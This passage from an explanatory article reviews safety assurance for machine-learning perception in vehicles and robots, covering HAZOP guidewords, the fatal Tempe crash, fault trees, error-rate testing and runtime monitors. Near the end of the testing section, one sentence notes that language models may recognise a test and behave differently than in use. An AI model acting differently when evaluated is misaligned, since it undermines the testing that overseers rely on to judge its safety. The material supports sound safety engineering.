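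The number of cases grows as the team adds detail. Molloy and McDermid admit that the tables need another column for operating modes, because an error in relative velocity has different effects when a car is pulling away from a standstill and when it is holding a steady speed. With two modes, the 60 cases would become 120. They hope manufacturers can share the results for standard functions, as happens in aviation, where engineers keep lists of known hazards and extend them for new designs. The Airbus A380, for example, has landing gear that steers actively, which adds the hazard of touching down with the wheels out of line.

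The number of cases stays small because very different errors share a row. A distance that is 1 metre too long and one that is 50 metres too long both count as "more". The relative-velocity row includes vehicles cutting into the gap, but it leaves out the possibility that a large enough error makes the car brake sharply and a driver behind hits it. A row for missed pedestrians also wouldn't show whether most of them used wheelchairs.

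The analysis can also overlook how long an error lasts. A system that misses a vehicle in one image may do no harm if it detects the vehicle in the next. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception in automated driving, therefore defines a hazardous misperception as a combination of a driving scenario and a pattern of errors. In one example, a car is waiting to turn left, and its perception system misses an approaching vehicle in so many consecutive images that the car begins the turn. The guideword "intermittent" should lead a team to discuss such patterns, but someone still has to decide how many missed images make an error hazardous.

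Each row also changes only one number. If the team considered errors in two of the four numbers together, there would be 150 combinations, or 450 cases on the three types of road. Some would be more dangerous than either error alone, such as overstating the distance while understating how fast the gap is closing. Molloy and McDermid recognise that one fault may affect several parts of a perception system, but they leave common-cause failure to later research.

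They also don't report testing the method against a known set of hazards. They filled in the tables themselves, and expect some readers to object that a competent designer would have found the same problems anyway. They reply that malfunctions of this kind keep appearing in cars already on the road. This shows a need for a better method, but not that theirs would meet it. When they published, they were starting to apply the method to a small delivery robot in a university building.

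### "Late" and "intermittent" in the Tempe crash

Molloy and McDermid illustrate two of their guidewords with a fatal crash. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide street in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no pedestrian crossing. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone.

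The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) names the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It also sets out what the software made of Herzberg in the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
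|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

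NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg's class changed repeatedly, so the software kept discarding the positions that showed she was walking across the road.

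The changes of class are a clear case of "intermittent". "Late" applies to the system's prediction that Herzberg would be in the car's way. Molloy and McDermid write that the system identified her as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, but NTSB found that it never did. The radar had detected something 5.6 seconds before impact, and NTSB calculates that full braking at any time in the next 3.5 seconds would have stopped the car before it reached her.

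A HAZOP team that applied the guideword "intermittent" to an object's class would have had to ask what the path software does when the class changes. An engineer who knew that software could have answered without knowing why the classifier kept changing its output. The design flaw was in how the software handled those changes, and Uber could fix it without explaining them. This is good support for the black-box approach, although the right question is easy to think of in hindsight.

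The team would also have needed to apply the guideword in the right place. If path prediction counts as part of "understand", a team working only at the handover to "decide" would have seen only a wrong path, because the code that discarded the earlier positions would have been inside the black box. To find that code, the team would have needed to add rows for the point where the classifier passes an object's class to the path software. A team that draws the box around a whole perception system can hide ordinary software that it could have examined.

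Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. The company then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. It told the NTSB that this version would have classified Herzberg correctly from about 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The new version included other changes, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the positions.

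The worksheet row for this deviation would have listed few safeguards, and the main one remaining was the operator. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and after that it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the test software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17, assuming its sensors worked ideally.

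### Restating the design intent

The team's wording of the intent determines what counts as a deviation. Uber had not designed its software to account for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing, even though its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators' training covered jaywalkers. If the intent was to predict how pedestrians at crossings would move, the software's failure to predict that Herzberg would cross was not a deviation. But the software did fail to meet a broader intent, such as "report every pedestrian in the path in time to stop".

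A statement like this supplies the missing design intent, and the guidewords then apply in the usual way. The system might report no pedestrian, report one late, or report one who isn't there.

Engineers still have to decide what the words mean. A woman pushing a bicycle could reasonably count as a pedestrian or as a bicycle. "In the path" requires a forecast of where she will be when the car arrives. "In time to stop" depends on the brakes as well as the model. Police in Tempe judged that the car could brake at 0.92 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity), which would stop it from 44 miles per hour in about 21 metres. Uber limited its software to 0.71 g and also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the car would need about 41 metres. If the model first reported a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, the car could stop in time with full braking but not within Uber's limits.

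A team using Molloy and McDermid's definitions has to make similar judgements about which elements of a scene are "relevant", how late is too late for "safe behaviour", and when the world model differs "significantly" from the road. Two teams could fill in the same worksheet differently without either making a mistake.

It is harder to write a requirement precise enough for a computer to check. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of ways to detect perception errors during operation, concludes that standard hazard analysis still produces high-level safety objectives for systems with learned perception, but that turning these into detailed requirements is "not straightforward". The survey describes an earlier project in which Machin and colleagues identified safety objectives with HAZOP-UML, the adaptation for robots, and rewrote them as formal conditions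 that a monitor could observe. That works for a quantity such as a robot's speed, but a monitor can't directly observe a pedestrian whom the camera system has missed.

Engineers can keep track of these decisions by following *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), which describes the wider process that Molloy and McDermid had in mind for the whole vehicle. The process first appeared in 2022, and York issued a revised version in July 2026. At each level of the design, engineers write safety requirements that preserve the intent of the level above and can be traced to it. An assessor can then find where somebody decided what "in time" means and challenge the decision.

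### Accurate outputs that cause harm

Guidewords help a team to find outputs that are wrong. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, start from the harm and ask how a model's output could contribute to it, whether or not the output is wrong. They sort hazardous outputs by accuracy, and by whether the model is performing as its developers expected from their validation tests. This gives four hazard contribution modes:

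| | Accurate output | Output with error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected performance** | A car correctly locates old lane markings that no longer apply, and follows them into the next lane | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem further away than it is, and the car drifts out |
| **Unexpected performance** | A drone banks left to avoid another aircraft, a manoeuvre that earned high rewards in training, when the rules of the air require both to bank right | A detector with good average results misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

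Smith and colleagues distinguish three limits on a model's error: one for calling an output accurate, one for meeting the requirement, and one for safety. Suppose a model estimates the distance to the edge of a lane. Its developers call an estimate accurate if it is within 10 centimetres of the true distance, and the requirement allows an error of 20. If the car has only 5 centimetres to spare on a narrow road, an estimate that is off by 8 centimetres counts as accurate and one that is off by 15 meets the requirement, but both are unsafe. Engineers have to derive the safety limit from what the whole vehicle can tolerate, and Smith and colleagues leave the method to others.

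A team can often tell whether an output is accurate by comparing it with the road, but it also needs to know which conditions the developers covered in their data and tests to tell whether the model's performance is expected. Smith and colleagues suggest that performance is unexpected mainly because the conditions in use differ from those in the training data or because the developers validated the model too narrowly. They think better development can prevent much of the expected inaccuracy, whereas dealing with unexpected inaccuracy depends more on detection and recovery during operation.

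They offer the four modes as a guide to thinking and don't claim that the list is complete. They intend the list to be used alongside failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each component of a system could fail. The two approaches differ most over accurate outputs, because a model that gives an accurate answer may not have failed.

The guidewords already cover the outputs with errors. The misplaced lane edge is a case of "more", and the missed pedestrian is a case of "no". Whether they also cover the accurate outputs depends on the design intent. When the car follows the old markings, it fulfils an intent to find painted lines but deviates from an intent to find the lines that currently mark the lane. The team can enter this deviation under "other than". The drone's manoeuvre likewise becomes a deviation, under "reverse", if the intent requires the drone to follow the rules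 of the air. But somebody has to think of roadworks or those rules while writing the intent, before the team starts on the guidewords.

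## How does a deviation become an error rate that testing can check?

A row in a HAZOP worksheet records what would happen if the model were wrong, but not how often the model will be wrong. For a pump, engineers can look up how often similar pumps have failed. A newly trained model has no such history, so engineers have to decide what error rate the system can tolerate and then test whether the model stays below it.

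Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build a fault tree from HAZOP rows, use it to set a limit on the model's error rate, and then estimate that rate from tests. They write "misclassification" in the worksheet's "cause" column and treat it as an event with a probability, as an engineer would treat a pump failure.

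### From a worksheet row to a fault tree

Dong and colleagues try the method on a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment such as pipelines and power cables. The robot follows a set path around a tank, and a learned detector has to recognise six objects, including an oil barrel, a pipe and the cage where the robot docks. The design intent is that the robot recognises every object due for inspection, avoids collisions, keeps a minimum distance from the equipment and docks safely.

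The team then applies guidewords to the data that passes between parts of the robot's software. One row reads, in substance:

| Data flow | Guideword | Cause | Consequence | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector to obstacle avoidance and path planning | Wrong value | Misclassification | Erratic navigation; unsafe distance from equipment; collision; failed inspection | Acoustic guidance; a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects; a larger distance when the classifier is uncertain |

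Some mitigations are new requirements, such as the minimum reliability, so the team adds them to the list and repeats the HAZOP.

A row like this doesn't convert directly into a fault tree, because one deviation can have several causes and consequences. Dong and colleagues therefore write out event chains, each linking one cause to one consequence. In their example, the chain begins with a misclassified object, passes through three intermediate events and ends with the robot too close to the equipment. Chains that end in the same hazard become branches of one fault tree. The hazard is the "top event", and the misclassification is a basic event, as in Kästner's train example.

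Engineers can use the finished tree to calculate the probability of the hazard from the probabilities of the basic events. They can also start with the highest probability of the hazard they can tolerate and work down the tree to set a limit for each component. They will usually try several ways of dividing the risk among the components, since improving the acoustic guidance may be cheaper than improving the classifier.

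The same data flow also has rows for "too late" and "no value", but the error rate that Dong and colleagues then define doesn't cover them. They say that timing, locating an object and tracking it each need a separate measure, and they leave those measures to future work.

### How often may the model be wrong?

The tolerable probability of the top event has to come from outside the tree. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators use. UK law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. They would compare the robot's safety with that of human divers or the operators of remote-controlled vehicles, but too few records of human performance exist. They therefore never set a figure for the top event or derive a limit for the classifier's error rate. Without that limit, they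 can't show that the error rate they estimate is low enough.

Invented figures can illustrate the missing step. Suppose the operators accept at most one loss of safe distance in 1,000 missions, and the robot meets 100 objects on each mission. Suppose that when the classifier is wrong, the acoustic guidance fails to keep the robot away one time in ten. If p is the chance of misclassifying an object, the expected number of losses per mission is 100 × p × 0.1. To keep this to at most 0.001, p must be at most 1 in 10,000.

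The target of one error in a billion that safety engineers would like usually applies to the whole system. A fault tree can give the model a much easier target if other equipment catches most of its errors, and this is the main reply to the objection about statistical error. The model's target depends heavily on how well that equipment works when the model is wrong. If the acoustic guidance failed in half of those cases, perhaps because the same clutter affected both, the limit for the model would drop to 1 in 50,000.

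### What the error rate means

Dong and colleagues call their measure the probability of misclassification per random input, or pmi. It is the chance that the model will get its next input wrong, if that input is drawn at random from the inputs it will meet in use. In symbols:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here λ is the pmi, x is an input, and the integral runs over all possible inputs. I(x) is 1 if the model misclassifies x and 0 if it doesn't. Op(x) is the operational profile, the probability density of each input in use, so each misclassified input counts in proportion to how likely it is to occur.

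If the inputs fall into a few types, the integral becomes a sum of each type's error rate multiplied by its share of use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 per cent accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a user there would see about 90.7 per cent accuracy, which is a pmi of about 9.3 per cent. Both testers calculated correctly, but their results differ from the user's because their test sets did not match the operational profile.

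Testers can estimate the integral in this definition from a random sample of inputs, as a pollster does with voters. This also answers the objection that a model's inputs are too numerous to list, although drawing the sample is difficult.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose testers draw n inputs independently from the operational profile and the model gets them all right. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n. Testers who want confidence C choose n so that this chance is no more than 1 − C, which gives:

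n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95 per cent confidence, n is close to 3/p. The table shows how quickly the work grows as p falls. The detector in the underwater study can process up to 100 images a second. The last column assumes that a person needs ten seconds to label an image.

| Error rate to rule out | Failure-free tests (95% confidence) | Computer time | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 seconds | 50 minutes |
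| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 seconds | 8 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 minutes | 83 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 hours | 8,300 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | About a year | 8.3 million hours |

Finding and labelling images usually limits testing more than computer time does. Checking an error rate limit of 1 in a million takes three million independent images. One machine can process them in a working day, but one person would need more than four years to label them.

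"95 per cent confidence" means that a model with an error rate of p or worse would pass the test at most 5 times in 100. It doesn't mean that a model that passes is 95 per cent likely to have an error rate below p.

A model also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, a model whose true error rate is 1 in 20,000 will complete 30,000 tests without an error only about 22 per cent of the time. A model with a rate of 1 in 100,000 will do so 74 per cent of the time. Testers can allow for occasional errors if they plan a longer test in advance. Allowing one error takes about 47,000 tests. They can't extend the test after an error until the figures look better, because a bad model would then have several chances to pass.

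### Are the tests independent?

A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes. These frames don't support a limit of 1 in 10,000, because a detector that recognises a barrel in one frame will almost certainly recognise it in the next. Dong and colleagues therefore count only the frame in which an object first appears clearly enough to classify. Their tank holds six objects, so a robot that met each one once per mission would need 5,000 missions to collect 30,000 such frames. Those frames would still show the same six objects, though the simulator adds some random variation.

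In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) warns that 2,000 related results can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones. We can estimate the difference with a standard formula from survey statistics. If 100 drives produce 20 results each, and results within a drive have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 results are worth about 190 independent ones. For image classifiers, Zhao lists duplicate images and groups of images from one source as common causes of the problem.

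### Does anyone know the operational profile?

Dong and colleagues assume that their dataset reflects the operational profile, but acknowledge that it often doesn't. Developers usually collect balanced training data, with plenty of examples of each class, so that the model does well on all of them. Such data has a higher proportion of rare objects, and a lower proportion of common ones, than the operational profile.

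Driverless-car developers often test a list of selected dangerous scenarios instead of driving at random. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that a developer can cover every scenario on the list and still not know the remaining risk, because the list doesn't include how often each scenario occurs. Difficult scenarios help find faults, but the number of faults is a poor guide to the failure rate. Zhao's 2026 article illustrates this with a study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2.

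Testers can use a deliberately difficult test set if they know how its mix of situations differs from real use, because they can then reweight the results. Wiesbrock proposes a way to model the mix in real use for automatic trains. Engineers state how common each kind of track, weather and signal is, and roughly how these depend on one another. An algorithm then fills in the rest and draws test cases. Ideally, engineers would divide the situations into classes within which the learned component's error rate is constant. Wiesbrock acknowledges that this is hardly possible in practice, but reports that in earlier experiments even rough models of the mix worked much better than choosing combinations without regard to frequency.

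Another approach is to treat the profile as uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on groups of language models working together, divides the inputs into types and uses a log to estimate how common each type is. It gives each share a range instead of a single figure, and the range is wider when the log is short. The final failure rate then includes this uncertainty.

Even with a correct profile, an average can hide failures that affect one group. In Kästner's example, a detector with a very low overall error rate consistently missed wheelchair users. To establish that it misses them in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, testers would need about 30,000 independent encounters with wheelchair users. *CUBICS* (2026) addresses part of this problem by estimating a perception component's reliability separately in each situation, but a group can get its own estimate only if someone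 has thought to separate it. In one of the paper's tests, the component runs through 5,000 simulated cycles in situations with known failure rates.

### Are the labels right, and do all errors matter equally?

Somebody has to label each test image with the correct answer. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 tests. Engineers can check those 30 cases by hand. They are less likely to notice when the label and the model are wrong in the same way, because the test counts that as a success. For example, the person labelling and the detector might both miss a pedestrian in dark clothes.

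The basic definition also counts every error once, whatever its effect. Misclassifying a red traffic light as green could kill someone, while misclassifying a green light as red mostly causes delay. Dong and colleagues recommend counting only the errors that affect safety, which the team can identify from the consequences already listed in the HAZOP worksheet. But the effect of an error can also depend on the situation. Misclassifying an object can be harmless at 20 metres and dangerous at half a metre, so the team may need several error rates with different limits.

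An average can hide a change that matters, as it did in the underwater study. Retraining the detector on deliberately disturbed images to make it more robust improved its estimated pmi. But its average precision on the docking cage, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed and false detections, fell from 0.91 to 0.71. Safe docking was one of the mission's four main requirements.

### Getting more out of each label

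Since labels are expensive, Dong and colleagues try to get more evidence from each one. They rely on the observation that, in image datasets, two pictures with different correct labels always differ by more than some minimum amount. If testers alter a labelled picture by less than that, they can assume the label still applies. They can then test the model on many altered versions of each picture, measure how often it is wrong, and weight the result by how common such pictures are in use. The method needs no knowledge of the model's internals, so it fits a black-box approach.

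The estimates can differ greatly from ordinary test results. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a model with a test error of 2.35 per cent had an estimated pmi of 0.047 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a model with a test error of 8.5 per cent had an estimated pmi of 31.5 per cent. The difference comes partly from the weights and partly from the altered pictures. Dong and colleagues assume that all small alterations are equally likely, but rain or a dirty lens doesn't change each pixel at random. An engineer who puts one of these figures into a fault tree relies on that assumption too.

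The simplest version of the method, which divides all possible inputs into small cells, makes a further assumption. Many cells contain no labelled example, so the researchers take the model's most frequent answer there as correct, on the grounds that the model is usually right. If the model is consistently wrong throughout such a cell, the method will record it as consistently right. Dong and colleagues recognise that this is a strong assumption and suggest paying people to label such regions, but testers would first have to find them, and these are the blind spots that worry critics of the black-box approach.

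The stated uncertainty also needs checking. In a small worked example with points on a square, the estimated pmi is 0.489 per cent and the upper confidence bound is 0.490 per cent. The published formula gives that bound only if the values listed as variances are actually standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound should be about 0.9 per cent.

### The limits of black-box testing

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing can't establish the very low failure rates that some systems need, even for ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. If engineers test one copy, the expected wait for the first failure is about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies, it is 114 years. If the program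 reads its inputs ten times a second, each mission contains 360,000 inputs, and the tolerable failure rate per input is about 3 in a million billion.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which testers removed faults from a program one at a time, and calculated that finding the last fault needed to reach the target would take about 340,000 years. Wiesbrock observes that engineers can't repair a learned component this way.

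Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive few inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, it could be tested to the same standard in 16 days. A detector judged once per object is closer to this exception than a flight-control computer is. But Butler and Finelli add that checking an answer can take longer than producing it, and a learned detector has this problem because its test data must be labelled.

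Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion by a different calculation in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer knows only that a program has run for a time t without failing, the probability for that observer that it will run for a further time s without failing is t / (t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and about a 9 per cent chance of running another 10,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see the program run for a billion hours without failing.

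The observer could start with more confidence, based on how the program was made. But Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer can conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the program will probably last a million hours only if they believed nearly that much before the test. For conventional software, some of that belief can come from simple design or mathematical proof. Under the strong black-box argument, nobody examines the model's interior, so that source of confidence is largely missing.

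Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They say that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but that it is now doubtful whether the simulator and the method of judging answers can be trusted. They also reject the common belief that they had set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about it.

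Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the main general standard for functional safety, recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

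For a learned component, testing can support a limit of 1 in 10,000 if the developers can collect some tens of thousands of representative, independent cases. A limit of 1 in a million is possible where data is plentiful, but 1 in a billion can't be shown before deployment. A fleet operator such as Waymo can gather far more evidence, but only once its cars are on the road. If the fault tree requires a lower error rate than testing can show, the designers have to add safeguards until the limit on the model is one that testing can check. They then need evidence that the safeguards don't fail at the same moments as the model. These tests also assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use, which is less certain for language models that can recognise a test.

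### What happens when the model is updated?

After retraining, the HAZOP rows and the shape of the fault tree still apply if the interface is the same. The probability attached to "misclassification" doesn't, because it came from tests on a different model. Zhao separates changes to the system from changes in how people use it and in how testers judge it, because each undermines a different part of the evidence:

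| Change | HAZOP rows | Test evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model and keep its interface | Still apply | Lapses, because the model may make different errors |
| Developers add a new class of object or a new output | Need new rows | Lapses |
| The system moves to a new city or climate | Need a check for new consequences | Can be reweighted if testers know the error rate for each situation and it stays the same |
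| Testers correct or redefine the labels | Still apply, unless the intent has changed | Needs rescoring, but the stored outputs can be reused |

Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a small repair to safety-critical software can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this fault could make the system. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Retraining changes more than most repairs do, since it can alter the model's behaviour on any input.

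A developer might instead argue that if ten retrained versions in a row have met the target, the next one probably will too. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of argument, in which the estimated chance of another success after n successes in n attempts, with no other information, is (n + 1) / (n + 2). For ten versions this is 11/12, so the next version has about an 8 per cent chance of missing the target. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that every attempt is alike.

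Once developers have 30,000 labelled images, they can repeat the tests on a new version in about five minutes. But the images count as fresh evidence only if the developers haven't used them to train or choose that version. If they retrain the model to correct its failures on some of the images, they can't use the same images to show that the new version is safe. Zhao suggests light monitoring between updates and a full round of testing after any important change. If a developer retrained every month and needed a new set of test cases each time, an error-rate limit of 1 in 10,000 would require about 1,000 new independent cases a day, and a limit of 1 in a million about 100,000.

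## What catches the model's errors during operation?

A model that has passed 30,000 tests may still get one input in 10,000 wrong, and nobody knows in advance which one. Safeguards outside the model have to prevent harm when that happens. They include runtime monitors, which check inputs, outputs or the state of the system as it runs, and simple physical barriers such as fences.

A monitor is only part of a safeguard, because someone or something has to act on its warning. Chambers assessed safeguards at British fuel depots before adapting HAZOP to a driverless factory vehicle. In *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, Chambers (2016) expects each layer of protection to detect a problem, choose a response and carry it out without help from any other safeguard.

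The response also needs a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without hurting anyone. A factory vehicle can usually reach one by stopping. A car in the fast lane of a freeway can't stop there safely, and an aircraft about to land can't stop at all, although its pilot can break off the approach.

| Safeguard | What it observes | What it triggers | Is there a safe state? |
|---|---|---|---|
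| Range or consistency check | The model's outputs | Rejects the output; the system uses the last good one or slows down | Yes, if the system can manage briefly without a new output |
| Novelty detector | The input, or the model's internal response to it | Rejects the model's answer, slows the system or alerts a person | Only if the system can manage without the model |
| Operating-domain detector | Position, weather, light | Refuses to start, or ends the task | Yes before the start, less surely halfway through |
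| Simple verified controller | Speed, distance and other physical quantities | Takes control from the model | Yes, if it takes over in time |
| Different sensor | The same hazard, by other physical means | Stops the system | Yes for a slow vehicle, not always for a fast one |
| Human | An alarm, a screen or the scene itself | Override or emergency stop | Depends on how much time is left |
| Physical barrier | Nothing | Nothing; it is always in place | None needed |

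### Range and consistency checks

A range check compares an output with what is physically possible, so it would reject the negative distance in the radar worksheet. A consistency check compares an output with earlier ones. Pedestrians don't vanish from the middle of an empty road, so if one disappears from the model's output, the software can keep the last known position and slow the car. A consistency check might also have reacted to the repeated changes in classification before the Tempe crash. Neither check needs access to the model's internals.

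*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a test of such a monitor, called FAME, on a driving detector. In 100 normal runs, FAME raised no false alarms. In 100 harder runs, the detector failed its safety requirement 31 times without any internal sign of trouble, and FAME warned of the failure in 29 of those cases. In one run, glare during a turn made the detector miss a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row, although the pedestrian was clearly visible before and after. FAME flagged the gap immediately.

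These results are good, but the test was small. By the formula for failure-free tests, 100 runs without a false alarm rule out only a false-alarm rate above about 3 in 100. The developers also tuned FAME's thresholds on normal and difficult data, so it may do worse in conditions they didn't think of.

Consistency checks look for contradictions, so they miss errors that produce none. If a detector never registers a wheelchair user, for example, its outputs are still consistent. Somebody also has to write the rules for each application, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that this takes expert knowledge of the task.

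### Novelty and operating-domain detectors

Engineers can check the model's operating conditions instead of its answers. An operating-domain detector compares the current conditions with those the designers planned for. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system meant only for freeways, in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can establish that the car is on a freeway. Checking for fog may take a camera and another learned component, which will make errors of its own.

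A novelty detector compares each input with the model's training data. The National Academies want every learned component to have one, but say it will never be perfect because a deep learning model learns only the features it needs for its training task. For example, if a model has learned to tell cars from lorries by size alone, it may represent a horse-drawn carriage the size of a car in much the same way as a car, and a detector that relies on this representation won't flag the carriage. Developers can train on more varied data, but they can't guarantee that the data varies in every way that will matter.

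Novelty detectors are also hard to test. Once developers collect examples of something new, they usually want to train the model on them, and then the examples are no longer new. Developers can hold some back for testing, but the result is valid only if the known novelties are representative of future ones. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. They say the same of operating-domain detectors, although independent teams can at least collect separate test data for those.

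Dario and colleagues measured how well such monitors work on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The model made an error on about 20 per cent of 2,212 test images. One monitor checked that the aircraft's position and angle were within the planned approach. A second looked for unusual brightness, colour saturation or detail in the image. A third compared signals inside the model with those it had produced when it was right. The percentages below follow from their published figures:

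| Monitor | Images rejected | Model's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 21% | 23% |
| Novelty | 19% | 20% |
| Model behaviour | 11% | 20% |
| All three | 41% | 48% |

The three monitors together rejected 41 per cent of the images. Rejecting that many at random would be expected to catch 41 per cent of the errors, so the monitors do only a little better than chance. The model had got most of the rejected images right, and these made up 31 per cent of the whole set. It was still wrong on about 18 per cent of the images the monitors accepted.

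The researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate the three types, and they judged the model strictly, so better monitors may exist. The novelty monitor was much more useful when they deliberately damaged the images. With the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 82 per cent of images, and the monitor rejected all of them. Rejecting them is the right response if heavy noise is rare and the pilot can land without the model. Dario and colleagues still conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

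Novelty detectors tend to miss the errors a model makes on familiar scenes. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested three standard novelty detectors on an object detector that found 64.3 per cent of the people in a set of everyday photographs. The novelty detectors removed photographs that they rated as unsafe, at a setting meant to lose 5 per cent of the good ones. In the remaining photographs, the object detector found only slightly more of the people, between 65.1 and 65.5 per cent. Most of its failures were on photographs similar to its training data, and novelty detectors are not designed to flag such photographs.

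The same researchers then trained a monitor on examples of the object detector's failures. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of a second, more general vision model, and it raised the figure to 84.5 per cent. In rain, snow and fog, the figure rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. Across six kinds of unfamiliar image, including these weather conditions, cartoons, sketches and tattoos, the average rose from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85 per cent for unfamiliar images too, which contradicts its detailed results.

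A monitor can always catch more errors if its designers accept more false alarms. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, measured this trade-off for a lidar detector. In 15 per cent of the test frames, the detector missed at least one road user ahead of the car or misplaced one by more than 3 metres. Their monitor follows the detector's internal signals over several frames:

| Faulty frames caught | Good frames with a false alarm |
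|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 95 per cent setting, the alarm would sound in about four frames out of five, and only about 18 per cent of the alarms would be correct. The detector's confidence predicted errors worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes contain both more missed road users and more confident detections. Yatbaz and colleagues offer the monitor as a lightweight supporting signal and don't claim it can assure safety on its own.

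How disruptive a false alarm is depends on how the system responds. The National Academies recommend that a system hedge when it is uncertain. A car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, which may also allow the cameras to identify it. Slowing slightly causes so little disruption that many false alarms are tolerable, but a car that slowed down in four frames out of five would be slow most of the time.

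These results also complicate treating the model as a black box, because several of the better monitors rely on its internal signals. Engineers can use these monitors without explaining the model, since a monitor only has to learn which internal patterns tend to accompany errors. But the monitor is a second learned component, and somebody must measure its error rate. Retraining the model changes its internal signals, so engineers will probably have to retrain and retest the monitor as well.

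### A simple controller that takes over

Engineers can also let the model control the system only while a simpler controller could still rescue it. This arrangement, known as the Simplex pattern, dates from the 1990s, when engineers wanted to try out complex control software without having to trust it. It works as follows:

1. The complex controller, which may include a learned component, runs the system in normal use.
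2. A simple controller stands by. Engineers have verified that it can bring the system to a safe state from a known range of conditions.
3. At each step, a switch checks whether the system would still be within that range if the complex controller kept control for one more step. If not, the simple controller takes over.

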